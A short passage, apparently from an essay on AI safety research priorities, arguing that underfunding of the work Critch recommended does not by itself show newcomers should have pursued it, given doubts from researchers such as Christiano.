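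Even if Critch was right, the lack of funding doesn't show that newcomers should have followed his advice. He expected the work he recommended to be neglected partly because researchers like Christiano doubted its value. If their doubts were justified, a small field would be a good outcome.
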